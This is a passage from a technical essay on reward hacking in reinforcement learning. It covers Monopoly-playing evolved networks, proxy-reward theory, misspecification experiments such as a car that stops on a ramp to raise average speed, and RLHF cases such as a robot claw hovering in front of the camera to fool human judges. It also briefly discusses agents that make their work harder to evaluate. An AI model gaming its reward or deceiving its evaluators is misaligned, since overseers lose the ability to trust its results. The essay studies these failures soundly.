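b2studios then switched to neural networks that could trade, and improved them with a method called NEAT, short for neuroevolution of augmenting topologies. Stanley and Miikkulainen (2001), in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*, designed it to evolve a network's wiring along with the strengths of its connections. The networks start small and grow by mutation, and NEAT can also cross two networks with different wiring. It sorts the population into species, because a new connection often makes a network worse at first. A network that competes mainly within its own species has some time to recover.

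So the Monopoly players learned by evolution and not by gradient-based reinforcement learning, although Stanley and Miikkulainen themselves tested NEAT on a reinforcement-learning task.

The networks played 11.2 million games in two weeks, or about nine per second. They first learned not to pay to get out of jail. Then they started bidding $3,000, twice a player's starting cash, for every property, and lost constantly. After that they learned to build houses and redeem mortgaged property, and they began to win. They played aggressively when ahead and passively when behind.

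The mortgaging came next and didn't last long. It probably ended because a mutant began to score better than its rivals and the program bred from it. Hamman writes that the AI worked out that "draws don't win tournaments", but evolution does not require any network to work that out.

Later networks made even trades and played much like experienced people. They favoured the orange group and the railroads most, and the reds also did well. They usually built eight or nine houses on a colour group. In the final phase, they declined to buy most of the properties they landed on, which sent those properties to auction under the rules, and then bid almost nothing for them.

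Both accounts treat this auction trick as a sign of deep understanding. It could also be a shared habit, like the tight spirals of the Tron players. If everyone bids $10 for a property worth $200, a player who bids $20 gets a bargain, so the low bids can last only until a rival learns to bid more. Neither account reports a match against people or the original bots, which would have helped show how good the final networks were.

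### What a lap of the board costs

A player who mortgages a property receives half its price in cash and keeps the property, but collects no rent on it. Redeeming it costs the amount borrowed plus 10%. New York Avenue, for example, costs $200, so its owner gets $100 for mortgaging it and pays $110 to redeem it. Nobody can build on a colour group while any property in it is mortgaged.

The average roll of two dice is 7, so a player lands on any given square about once every seven laps. The two tax squares charge $200 and $100, which averages 300 / 7, or about $43, per lap. If nobody collects rent, each player therefore gains about $157 per lap.

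The 28 properties cost $5,690 in total. If four players buy equal shares and mortgage everything, each pays about $1,423 and gets $711 back, which leaves $789 of the $1,500 they started with. Each player's cash then grows by $157 per lap, so on average nobody goes bankrupt, and the game ends only when the program stops it.

To break the draw, a player has to charge opponents more than their $157. The average cost to each opponent per lap is:

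- about $114 if one player owns all four railroads (4 × $200 / 7)
- about $143 for the orange group with seven houses ($1,000 / 7)
- about $193 for the orange group with eight houses ($1,350 / 7)
- about $414 for the orange group with hotels ($2,900 / 7)

Eight houses on the orange properties are enough to bankrupt a player, but seven are not, and neither are the railroads alone. This fits the networks' reported preference for eight or nine houses surprisingly well, though it may be partly a coincidence, since the threshold varies between groups and is seven houses for the reds.

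These averages ignore the Chance and Community Chest cards, time spent in jail, and luck. A player with $300 can go bankrupt on a single rent of $550, even if the average looks healthy. The averages also assume players land on every square equally often, but they land on jail far more than on any other. The orange properties are six, eight and nine squares past jail, so 14 of the 36 rolls take a player from jail straight to one of them, and the real cost of orange hotels is probably above $414.

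### Could one player have broken the draw?

If three players mortgage everything and the fourth redeems New York Avenue, the game still ends in a draw. Redeeming it costs $110 and brings in $16 whenever an opponent lands there, or about $7 per lap from all three. The game also ends in a draw if the fourth player owns and redeems all the railroads, because each opponent still gains $43 per lap. If the score depends only on results, neither change affects it, so the mortgaging draw is not a strict equilibrium.

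A bigger change can win the game. A player who owns the orange group can redeem it for $308 and add eight houses for $800, which takes about two laps of saving with a reserve of $789. Hotels cost more, but with them each opponent loses $257 per lap after income. An opponent with $2,000 lasts about eight laps and one with $4,000 lasts twice as long, so the builder has to start early if the program stops games after a fixed number of turns.

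The builder has little to fear in the meantime, because opponents who have mortgaged everything collect no rent. The hard part is getting a complete colour group if the others refuse to sell, but luck sometimes provides one. The four bots that never traded produced a winner in 30% of their games, so each won 7.5% on average. Suppose a lone builder did equally well against three mortgaging opponents and never lost. The average scores, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, would be:

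| Value of a draw | Everyone mortgages | Lone builder | Everyone builds and someone wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.25 |
| 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

As long as a draw is worth less than a win, a player can gain by being the only one to build instead of mortgaging, so the draw is not even a weak equilibrium. If nobody could ever complete a colour group, the draw would be a weak equilibrium, because no player could change the result alone.

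The draw is best described as a plateau for a search that makes small changes. Redeeming one property or building a few houses doesn't change the score, which rises only when a player redeems a group and then builds heavily on it.

The value of a draw matters more for networks that build badly. Suppose a network wins one game in 100, goes bankrupt in ten and draws the rest. If a draw is worth 0, it still scores better than a network that never wins. If a draw is worth 1/2, it scores 0.455, less than the 0.5 it would get by always drawing, so selection would remove it. Mortgaging everything could then be a local peak, at least until a network appeared that won more often than it lost.

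A half-point draw also makes mortgaging the best outcome for a group of four. Two players share one point whether or not they draw, but four players who draw would share two points, so they would all do better by mortgaging than by competing. This resembles the prisoner's dilemma more than the stag hunt, because the group does best if everyone mortgages, but each player does better still by building. If a draw is worth 0, both the group and the individual player gain by giving up mortgaging.

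### How the phase may have started and ended

The spread of mortgaging among networks that had already begun to win is easier to explain if a draw was worth more than a loss. The networks already played passively when they were behind, and mortgaging gives a losing player cash to survive on. The average $711 pays for almost three more laps against orange hotels, which might be enough to turn a loss into a draw if the game has a turn limit. Networks that mortgaged more readily would then have scored better, until they were all doing it from the start. This is a guess, and the habit could also have spread by chance, because luck with the dice affects every network's score.

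The phase may have ended when a mutation in a few connections brought back the whole sequence of redeeming property and building, which the networks had already learned. A single mutation may be enough to produce a strategy that takes many moves to carry out in the game.

Such a mutant would also have been easy to spot, because a network that wins seven games in 100 stands out in a population that never wins. On the fifty-step path to the goal, by contrast, a slightly better mutant still scored zero in practically every trial. NEAT's species may also have helped by giving unusual networks some protection from the majority.

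### Was it reward hacking?

Hamman calls the mortgaging phase "reward hacking, where agents discover locally stable but globally useless strategies". That definition better describes an agent stuck in a poor strategy than one exploiting a flaw in its reward.

The label has some merit. b2studios wanted networks that won at Monopoly, but these had found a reliable way to avoid losing instead. If a draw was worth half a point, they scored twice as much on average as evenly matched players who played to a finish. The scoring rule would then have had a design fault, because it would have given the whole population a reason to draw.

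But even under that rule, a network could score more by winning, and the search soon moved on. Krakovna's list leaves out solutions that are merely suboptimal, so it would exclude this case. If a draw was worth 0, the label makes no sense, because the networks were getting the lowest possible score.

The term "reward hacking" would be correct if a draw counted as much as a win, for example if each network got a point for every game in which it avoided bankruptcy. Mortgaging everything would then earn the maximum, and a better search could not find a higher score. The phase was short, which is some evidence against such a rule but doesn't exclude it. A network that built houses would keep its own point while making its opponents lose theirs, so selection could favour building even though it didn't raise the builder's own score.

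The networks were most likely stuck temporarily on a plateau. Better search was enough to get them off it, but a change to the game could have done so too. The World Economic Forum's *How Monopoly is helping create the AI of the future* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers charged players a wealth tax for passing Go instead of paying them $200. The researchers wanted to help AI adapt to unexpected events, but their rule would also have ended the mortgaging draws. Without the $200, the ordinary taxes alone would use up a reserve of $789 in about 18 laps, and the wealth tax would bankrupt players sooner.

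### Rewards in other Monopoly agents

Published Monopoly agents have mostly learned from a reward during the game, and small details of the formula decide whether mortgaging pays. Bailis, Fachantidis and Vlahavas (2014), in *Learning to play Monopoly*, trained a Q-learning agent with the reward

r = x / (1 + |x|) + m / p, where x = c × v / p.

Here p is the number of players, m is the agent's share of all the players' cash, and c is a constant that controls the scale. The value v is the total value of the agent's properties minus the total value of its opponents' properties.

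Bailis and colleagues don't mention any deduction for mortgages. If there was none, mortgaging raised the reward immediately. For example, if two players have $500 each and one raises another $500 by mortgaging, that player's share of the cash rises from 1/2 to 2/3. This adds about 0.08 to the reward, while v stays the same. An agent that mortgaged everything for this reason would be hacking its reward, unless the lost rent eventually outweighed the gain. The trained agent does not seem to have done this, since it won 694 of 1,000 games against a simple rule-based player and a random one.

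*Decision Making in Monopoly using a Hybrid Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach* (Bonjour, Haliem et al., 2021) did deduct mortgages in its reward, which is the agent's net worth divided by the combined net worth of the other players still in the game. Net worth is cash plus property, and a property outside a complete colour group counts for 1.5 times its price after subtracting any mortgage.

New York Avenue therefore adds $300 to its owner's net worth. Mortgaging it reduces that to $150 but brings in $100 in cash, so net worth falls by $50. Redeeming it for $110 raises net worth by $40. With this reward, the mortgaging draw would no longer be a plateau, because redeeming each property would raise the reward at once, even if the game still ended in a draw. Bonjour and colleagues also found that rewarding an agent only at the end of the game did not work well for the full version of Monopoly.

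The reward formula allows for an extra reward of c for winning and −c for losing, but the best agent trained with c set to 0 and so received nothing for winning. It still won 91.65% of its games against three programmed opponents, because getting richer than everyone else usually leads to winning. An agent with a big lead could, though, collect more reward by keeping a poor opponent in the game, much as the StarCraft agents waited for enemy shields to recover. The results show no sign of this, since the wins in each test of 2,000 games against the programmed players add up to 2,000, leaving no draws.

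The opponents were programmed to trade for complete colour groups and build on them, so a learner was unlikely to reach a draw with them by playing passively.

Monopoly games can also drag on because of how a program searches for moves. *Learning to Play Monopoly with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Sammul, 2018) examined a method that chooses a move by sampling possible continuations. The method tends to sample types of action with few options too rarely, such as ending a turn, so play becomes long and can go round in circles. Bonjour and colleagues' version of the game illustrates the imbalance, with 2,268 ways to offer an exchange of properties and only one way to conclude a player's actions. A program with this problem can fail to finish a game even if it has nothing to gain from a draw.

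### Preserving the score in MiniHedgemony

A student project at Stanford University produced draws that probably did come from the reward. *MiniHedgemony* (Wang and Soatto, 2025) simplifies a wargame that the research organisation RAND developed for defence planners. An attacker and a defender allocate limited resources over 20 turns, choosing their actions at the same time.

Wang and Soatto first trained each side for 150 million steps against a rule-based opponent, because two random players might have reinforced each other's bad habits. They then used a small league with frozen copies of earlier players. With the game's own scoring as the reward, later players consistently beat earlier ones over roughly 50 generations.

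The researchers also tried two altered rewards to see whether they would produce more cautious or disciplined strategies. One penalised bad outcomes more heavily, and the other penalised actions. Instead, many games ran out of time, and both sides sometimes learned to preserve their score rather than fight.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a fight earns 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, while running out of time earns 0. Two evenly matched players average 0 whether they fight or wait. If a penalty makes losses count double, fighting averages −0.5, and a player must win more than two fights in three to gain from it. When both sides wait, a player who starts a fight is worse off on average, so waiting is a strict equilibrium, unlike the mortgaging draw in Monopoly. Adding old opponents from the league would not change this, because the reward itself favours waiting.

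Wang and Soatto similarly think that the original game already rewarded caution and that the penalties rewarded it a second time. But they report that the altered rewards suppressed exploration, and that these runs never became stable enough for a proper comparison with the others. Some of the players may therefore have been stuck in passive play that scored poorly even under the altered reward.

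Neither penalty was potential-based, so the guarantee of Ng and colleagues did not apply. Wang and Soatto point out that with several learners, even a potential-based reward can affect which equilibrium the players reach, although it leaves the game's equilibria unchanged.

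## What theory proved about imperfect rewards, 2022 to 2026

Potential-based shaping is safe because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Most proxy rewards lack this guarantee, because the designer forgot something or measured what was easy to measure. From 2022 onwards, researchers tried to work out how far a proxy can differ from the intended goal before optimising the proxy does harm. For each policy, they compared the proxy return, which the agent is trained to maximise, with the true return, which it would collect if the reward expressed the intended goal perfectly.

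Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if some change in policy raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. If no such change exists, they call it unhackable.

### Three rooms to clean

The paper's example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is truly worth 1, but the proxy rewards only a clean attic. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen has a true return of 2 and a proxy return of 0, while cleaning only the attic has a return of 1 on both measures. The proxy is hackable because a robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises its proxy return but lowers its true return.

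A proxy that gives a reward of 1 each for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, and ignores only the kitchen, is unhackable because any plan with a higher proxy return cleans at least one more of those two rooms, and the kitchen is worth no more than that room.

A proxy can also be too coarse. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy assigns 1 to each. This proxy is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth at least 2.5 and a single room at most 2. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy becomes hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone. A designer can therefore leave out details as long as together they do not outweigh any single detail the proxy includes.

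The safe proxies are safe only if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. They can fail if it cleans a room with some probability. For example, under the proxy that ignores the kitchen, a robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time has an average proxy return of 0.5 and an average true return of 1.5. If it stops cleaning the kitchen and cleans the attic 60% of the time, both returns are 0.6, so the proxy return rises while the true return falls by more than half.

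### Every reward is a direction

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general, using visit counts. A policy's visit count for a state and action is the expected number of times the agent takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. In the crossroads example, looping forever was worth 19.4 × r because the step that pays the reward r has a visit count of 19.4. For any policy,

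return = the sum, over all states and actions, of reward × visit count.

The return is therefore linear in the visit counts. If one policy's visit counts are the average of two others', so is its return.

If we treat the visit counts as coordinates, each policy is a point and each reward is a direction. A policy's return depends on how far its point lies in the reward's direction. For example, if the true return rises to the north on a flat map and the proxy return rises to the north-east, moving two kilometres east and one south raises the proxy return but lowers the true return.

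Such a step exists whenever the two directions differ, even by one degree, as long as there is some room around the starting point. Policies that choose actions at random have this room because their probabilities can go slightly up or down. Two rewards avoid a conflict only if they point the same way, and so rank all policies identically, or if one of them gives every policy the same return, and so has no direction. Over all stochastic policies, a useful proxy is therefore unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does.

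The theorem still holds if we consider only good policies, meaning those within some fixed margin of the best return, however small, or only policies that choose one action at least 99% of the time in every state. This is because both sets include policies whose action probabilities can change slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

### A short list of policies

The result is weaker if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues argued that every reward then forms an unhackable pair with some other reward that ranks the policies differently and doesn't value them all equally. To find one, they rotate the reward's direction until two policies first tie, just before they would swap places. At that point, no pair of policies has reversed its order.

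*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a small gap in this theorem, which fails when all the visit counts lie on one line. This happens, for example, when the only two policies are looping forever and heading for the goal. If a second reward ranks the same policy higher as the first does, the rankings are identical. If it ranks the other policy higher, the pair is hackable. The only remaining possibility is that it ranks both equally, which gives the agent nothing to learn. The correction excludes such cases and leaves the broader conclusion intact.

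A finite list fairly describes the options of a designer choosing between three finished controllers. The stricter theorem applies to a neural network in training, because training adjusts its action probabilities continuously.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees that a harmful change of policy exists, but not that training will find it. It applies to every reward that ranks policies even slightly wrongly, including rewards that have produced excellent agents. It therefore can't be used to predict whether training on such a reward will succeed or fail as it did with the boat in the lagoon.

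Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict. It treats the two rewards alike, so a policy with a low proxy return and a high true return also counts against the proxy. They point out that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, so it hardly matters if a dishwashing reward ranks that policy too low. They suggest that later work weigh each disagreement by its size and by the chance of meeting it in training. For now, they advise designers to train a policy on a learned reward in a controlled setting, then check the policy before relying on it.

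### The car that stopped on the ramp

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* tested whether training finds the harmful changes. It used nine faulty rewards across four simulated tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting Covid restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. Four of the rewards included the right concerns but weighted them incorrectly, four measured the wrong quantity, and one measured traffic on only part of the road.

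The researchers varied capability mainly by changing the size of the agent's network, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. They also tried longer training, finer control over a car's acceleration, and more infection tests, which gave the Covid agent better information. The true reward fell sharply in four cases and more gradually in one other.

One of the sharp drops came in a task where cars on a ramp had to merge onto a highway. Simulated human drivers controlled most of the cars, and the agent controlled the rest. The designer wanted short commutes, but the proxy was average speed. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped on the ramp and stayed there, so the more numerous cars on the highway never had to brake.

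An example with invented figures shows why stopping gives a higher average speed than merging. Suppose 19 cars on the highway travel at 20 metres per second, and slow to 18 when one car merges at 15. The average speed across all 20 cars is 17.9 if the car merges and 19 if it stops. But over a one-kilometre trip, the average commute is 56 seconds if the car merges, and has already reached 77.5 seconds if the car has waited for ten minutes. Waiting longer doesn't lower the average speed any further, but the stopped car's commute time grows without limit.

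Here only the larger networks found the hack. The other measures of capability give weaker evidence of a link between capability and hacking. Finer control and more infection tests lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same, so those agents were not exploiting the proxy more successfully. In a version of Riverraid that rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks also did better on the true reward, the game's score, because they flew further and earned points at checkpoints.

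The insulin task shows that whether an agent counts as reward hacking depends on which goal is chosen as the true reward. The proxy was the patient's health risk, and the true reward was the cost of treatment, including emergency visits at $1,350 and insulin at $0.32 a unit. Larger networks reduced the risk but used so much insulin that the total cost rose. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) used a similar task with health as the true reward and the cost of insulin as part of the proxy. The pair is hackable either way, but an agent that improved health at a higher total cost would be reward hacking in the first study and doing what was intended in the second.

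The researchers also tried to detect hacking without looking at the true reward, by comparing each agent's choices with those of a trusted agent that had a small or medium-sized network. Each of their detectors did little or no better than guessing on at least one of five tasks.

### When to stop optimising

If the true return rises before it falls, a designer could stop training in time. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses visit counts to explain why the return starts to fall and to work out when to stop.

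The visit counts of all possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces, like a cut gem. Training starts inside the shape and moves in the proxy reward's direction. As long as the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees from the proxy's, the true return rises too. When the path reaches a face, it can't continue straight, so it turns and follows the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy return, which may lower the true return.

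In an invented example, a robot divides three hours between vacuuming, scrubbing and standing idle. The proxy reward is 2 for an hour of vacuuming and 1 for an hour of scrubbing, but their true values are 1 and 3.

| Hours of vacuuming, scrubbing, idling | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 3, 0, 0 | 6 | 3 |

At first, the robot can raise the proxy return fastest by vacuuming instead of idling, which also increases the true reward. Once it has no idle time left, it can raise the proxy return further only by giving up scrubbing.

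Karwowski and colleagues' rule uses the proxy gain per unit of distance between successive points. This is greatest while the path runs straight along the proxy's direction, and it drops when the path has to turn. Training should stop when

proxy gain / distance < sin(θ) × greatest possible gain per unit of distance,

where θ is the largest angle that the designer thinks could separate the proxy from the true reward. The robot's first move gains about 1.41 per unit, the greatest possible, and its second gains 0.71, exactly half as much. Since sin(30°) is 0.5, the robot should stop after the first move if the true reward could be more than 30 degrees away. In this example the angle is about 71 degrees, so stopping is right. It still leaves the robot with a true return of 5, when scrubbing for three hours would earn 9.

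Karwowski and colleagues optimized proxy rewards in small artificial worlds, such as grids and trees, where each proxy mixed the true reward with a random one. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. By Skalse and colleagues' theorem, every proxy that ranked policies at all differently from the true reward was hackable, so in these worlds hackability was a poor predictor of whether the true return would fall. The percentage is little guide to how often this happens in practice, because designers do not choose their rewards at random.

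The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle θ could fall, even if most would still rise. The designer also needs a reliable value for θ, because the guarantee doesn't hold if the real angle is larger.

Each new face changes the path's direction, so the true return could in principle switch between rising and falling more than once. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that this can't happen for certain families of policies in which a single parameter sets the strength of optimisation. As that parameter increases, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once.

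### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues think Skalse and colleagues' definition sets too strict a standard for proxies. Designers choose a proxy because it seems to track the goal in the behaviour they have in mind, so Laidlaw and colleagues' definition starts from a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

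Average speed passes the correlation test, since faster traffic usually means shorter commutes. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the correlation provides almost no evidence about a car that does.

This suggests penalising an agent for going where the reference policy rarely goes. Let ρ be the correlation, and measure each gain over the reference policy in standard deviations of the reward concerned. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

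true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)).

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the agent's visits have moved from those of the reference policy. Each state-action pair has a ratio, which is the agent's share of visits to that pair divided by the reference policy's share. χ² is the average of this ratio over the agent's visits, minus 1.

Suppose the correlation ρ is 0.8. An agent with a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1.44 is guaranteed a true gain of at least (1 − 0.72) / 0.8 = 0.35. If its proxy gain rises to 1.5 but χ² grows to 9, the bound falls to (1.5 − 1.8) / 0.8, or about −0.38, so the agent may do worse than the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train the agent to maximise its proxy return minus a multiple of √χ². The multiple can be smaller when the correlation is stronger.

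Developers of language models already penalized the trained policy for straying from a reference policy, but the penalty compares the two policies' choices in each situation, not the situations they reach. Small differences in choice can add up. An agent that gives slightly too little insulin every five minutes makes nearly the same choices as a good doctor, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

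The usual penalty also measures distance by KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two shares. If the reference policy is stopped 1% of the time and the agent half the time, KL is about 1.6 and √χ² about 4.9. If the reference policy is stopped only 0.1% of the time, KL rises to 2.8 and √χ² to 15.8, so the new penalty increases much more for behaviour that is very rare under the reference policy.

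The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands. In the tomato task, a robot can stand in a sprinkler that makes all the plants look watered.

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on choices | χ² penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
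| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Covid | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent did worse than the reference policy. The χ² penalty on visits prevented this in all four tasks, but in the Covid task it allowed only 11% of the gain available from training on the true reward, compared with about 85% in the traffic and insulin tasks. Choosing the best penalty strength also requires some way to measure the true reward, which designers often lack.

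The tomato result may reflect imperfect search as well as a good penalty. Agents trained on the true reward scored lower on that reward than agents trained on the penalised proxy, so they had not found the best policy.

The penalty also keeps an agent out of any state the reference policy never visits, because χ² is infinite for an agent that visits one. So an agent trained this way could never discover something as unfamiliar as AlphaGo's Move 37 unless the reference policy occasionally tried it.

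Two later methods build on the same definition. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains the agent against a set of sufficiently correlated rewards instead of a single one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct the proxy and proves, under its assumptions, that the best policy for the repaired reward does at least as well as the reference policy.

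### Faulty simulators and very capable agents

The Doom agent that made fireballs disappear had a sensible reward but a faulty simulator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends hackability to such cases. A simulator is exploitable if one policy has a higher return than another in the simulator but a lower return in the real environment. When all stochastic policies are considered, a simulator is exploitable if its ordering of policies by return differs at all from the real one, unless every policy has the same return in the simulator or every policy has the same return in the real environment.

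The earlier proof doesn't carry over, because the return is linear in the rewards but not in the probabilities of what happens next. The new proof uses small changes to a policy's action probabilities. If some change raises the return in the simulator and lowers it in reality, the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. If no such change exists anywhere, the two rankings must be identical. The same argument proves Skalse and colleagues' theorem as a special case. But their guarantee for finite lists has no equivalent here, so there may be no safe simulator even for a short list of policies.

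The researchers then ignored small reversals, as Skalse and colleagues had suggested for rewards. Whether a simulator is accurate enough then depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose each reward lies between 0 and 1, and the simulator misplaces at most 1% of the probability at any step. If the agent looks about 11 steps ahead (a discount factor of 0.91), no policy can beat another by more than 1 point of return in the simulator and lose to it by more than 1 point in reality. If the agent looks about 100 steps ahead (a discount factor of 0.99), a policy can win by almost 50 points in the simulator and lose by almost 50 in reality, when the highest possible return is 100.

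In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider agents capable enough to find the best policy for any reward. They compare two robots that have no information about the intended goal. A humanoid robot controlled by a random, untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward would rearrange the world to increase that reward, probably with disastrous results for people.

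Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed reward for outcomes tends towards catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about the goal. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids this and gives valuable results, much as using smaller networks did in the traffic task. The argument depends heavily on the reward staying fixed. They acknowledge that most known hacks were harmless and that designers could usually correct the objective.

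An agent might also interfere with correction. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes agents that shift their effort towards whatever the evaluation covers from agents that make their work harder to evaluate. More thorough evaluation helps against the first kind, but the paper offers only conjectures about the second.

### Learners that never reach the hack

None of the results from 2022 to 2024 explains why a learner gets stuck at a low proxy score. Skalse and colleagues compare pairs of policies and make no assumptions about how training moves between them. Karwowski and colleagues use value iteration, which calculates good policies from a full description of the world, so their agents do not need to explore.

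The crossroads agent with a loop reward of 2 gets stuck, even though its return is a linear function of its visit counts and a linear function on a convex solid has no poor local optima. It gets stuck because a small change in visit counts can require a complete change of behaviour in rarely visited states. If the agent took the path to the goal on one in every hundred visits to the crossroads, and always went all the way, its return would rise from 38.8 to about 42.5, while its visit counts would shift only part of the way towards those of the goal policy. Even rarer trips would also raise the return, with a smaller shift. But on each trip the agent would have to make the right choice at all fifty steps, in states it has almost never visited.

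Laidlaw and colleagues' definition can mislabel a stuck agent's behaviour as reward hacking. They say that reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Read literally, this includes the simulated cheetah on its back if the reference policy can run. Also checking the proxy score would avoid this mistake.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) covers part of the problem for language models. It studies reward models, which are networks trained to predict judgements and used as the reward. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, the policy is on something close to a plateau and learns slowly, even if the model ranks those answers correctly.

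*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows how a gradient method can stall at a mediocre answer. In the simplest version of its setting, training strengthens each answer at a rate equal to its probability times how far its reward exceeds the current average. Suppose a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.5 and a probability of 30%, the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, and all others earn 0. The average reward is 0.16, so the mediocre answer strengthens at a rate of 0.3 × 0.34 = 0.102 and the best at only 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084. The policy moves towards the mediocre answer and, from some starting points, can stay near it arbitrarily long.

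If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, the average drops to 0.01. The best answer now strengthens at a rate of 0.0099, while the mediocre one slowly weakens. A policy can therefore learn the goal faster from an incorrect reward than from the correct one. For the same reason, credit for partly correct answers can slow learning if the policy is initially much more likely to produce them than fully correct ones. The robot arm that held on to its brick instead of stacking it had a similar problem.

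Shang and colleagues' proofs assume that a whole answer is a single choice and that there is one learner, trained with the exact gradient. They do not cover an agent that has to take fifty correct steps before it receives any reward, or a population of Monopoly-playing agents that all mortgage their property.

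## Rewards learned from judgement and agents with prior knowledge, 2017 to 2024

In most of the cases so far, a designer wrote the reward by hand. But people can often recognise a good backflip without being able to write a formula for one. From 2017, researchers increasingly trained reward models on human judgements, hoping to capture the intent that hand-written rewards leave out. Later they also used language models as judges, because these models have learned a great deal from human writing about what people want.

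In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed training a reward model to learn from the user what to achieve, and using reinforcement learning to work out how to achieve it. The plan assumes that a network can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. If both assumptions hold, the problems caused by badly specified rewards should disappear. Leike and colleagues stressed that success was not guaranteed. They also thought that a more capable agent could either produce more surprising behaviour or get better at avoiding harm.

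### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips of an agent, each one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. Their reward model assigns a reward to every step and adds these up over each clip. If the totals are R₁ and R₂, it predicts that a person will prefer the first clip with probability

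P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

With totals of 3 and 2, P is about 73%. The prediction error is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, if the person chooses the first clip, and −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, if they choose the second. Training adjusts the network to reduce the sum of these errors, so an unexpected answer changes the rewards more than an expected one. Chess ratings similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict who will win.

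The agent trains on the predicted rewards while people keep comparing new clips. Christiano and colleagues averaged the predictions of several reward models and asked people mainly about clips the models disagreed about. They also allowed for human error by assuming that one answer in ten was random.

People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's experience. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a reward, from 900 comparisons collected in under an hour.

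Human judgement can also help a stuck agent. In the driving game Enduro, an agent exploring at random rarely passes another car. People gave credit for any progress towards passing, which worked as reward shaping. The agent trained on their judgements did better than one trained on the game's score with the same kind of algorithm.

The comparisons have to continue throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, the agent in the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and the same rally repeated endlessly. These rallies resemble the Monopoly draws, but they happened because the reward model had seen only early play and so had learned only part of the goal. The agent was already maximising this partial reward, so a better search would not have helped, but new comparisons could correct the reward.

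### The claw in front of the camera

New comparisons help only if people can see what happened. In another task from the same project, people watched a simulated robot claw on a screen and judged its attempts to grasp an object. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be holding it. Dharna and colleagues explain that the judges had a single viewpoint, which made it hard to tell how far the claw was from the object.

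This was reward hacking because the behaviour earned approval even though the claw had not grasped the object. The reward model correctly predicted people's judgements, but those judgements were wrong. More judgements from the same viewpoint would have reinforced the mistake. The behaviour was also easier to find than a real grasp, which requires fine control of the claw.

The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that helped people estimate depth, without needing to change the reward formula or the learning algorithm. Someone watching a flat picture could not check the grasp at a glance the way someone in the room could have, so Leike and colleagues' assumption that judging is easier than doing depends on what the judge can see.

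### Measuring over-optimisation

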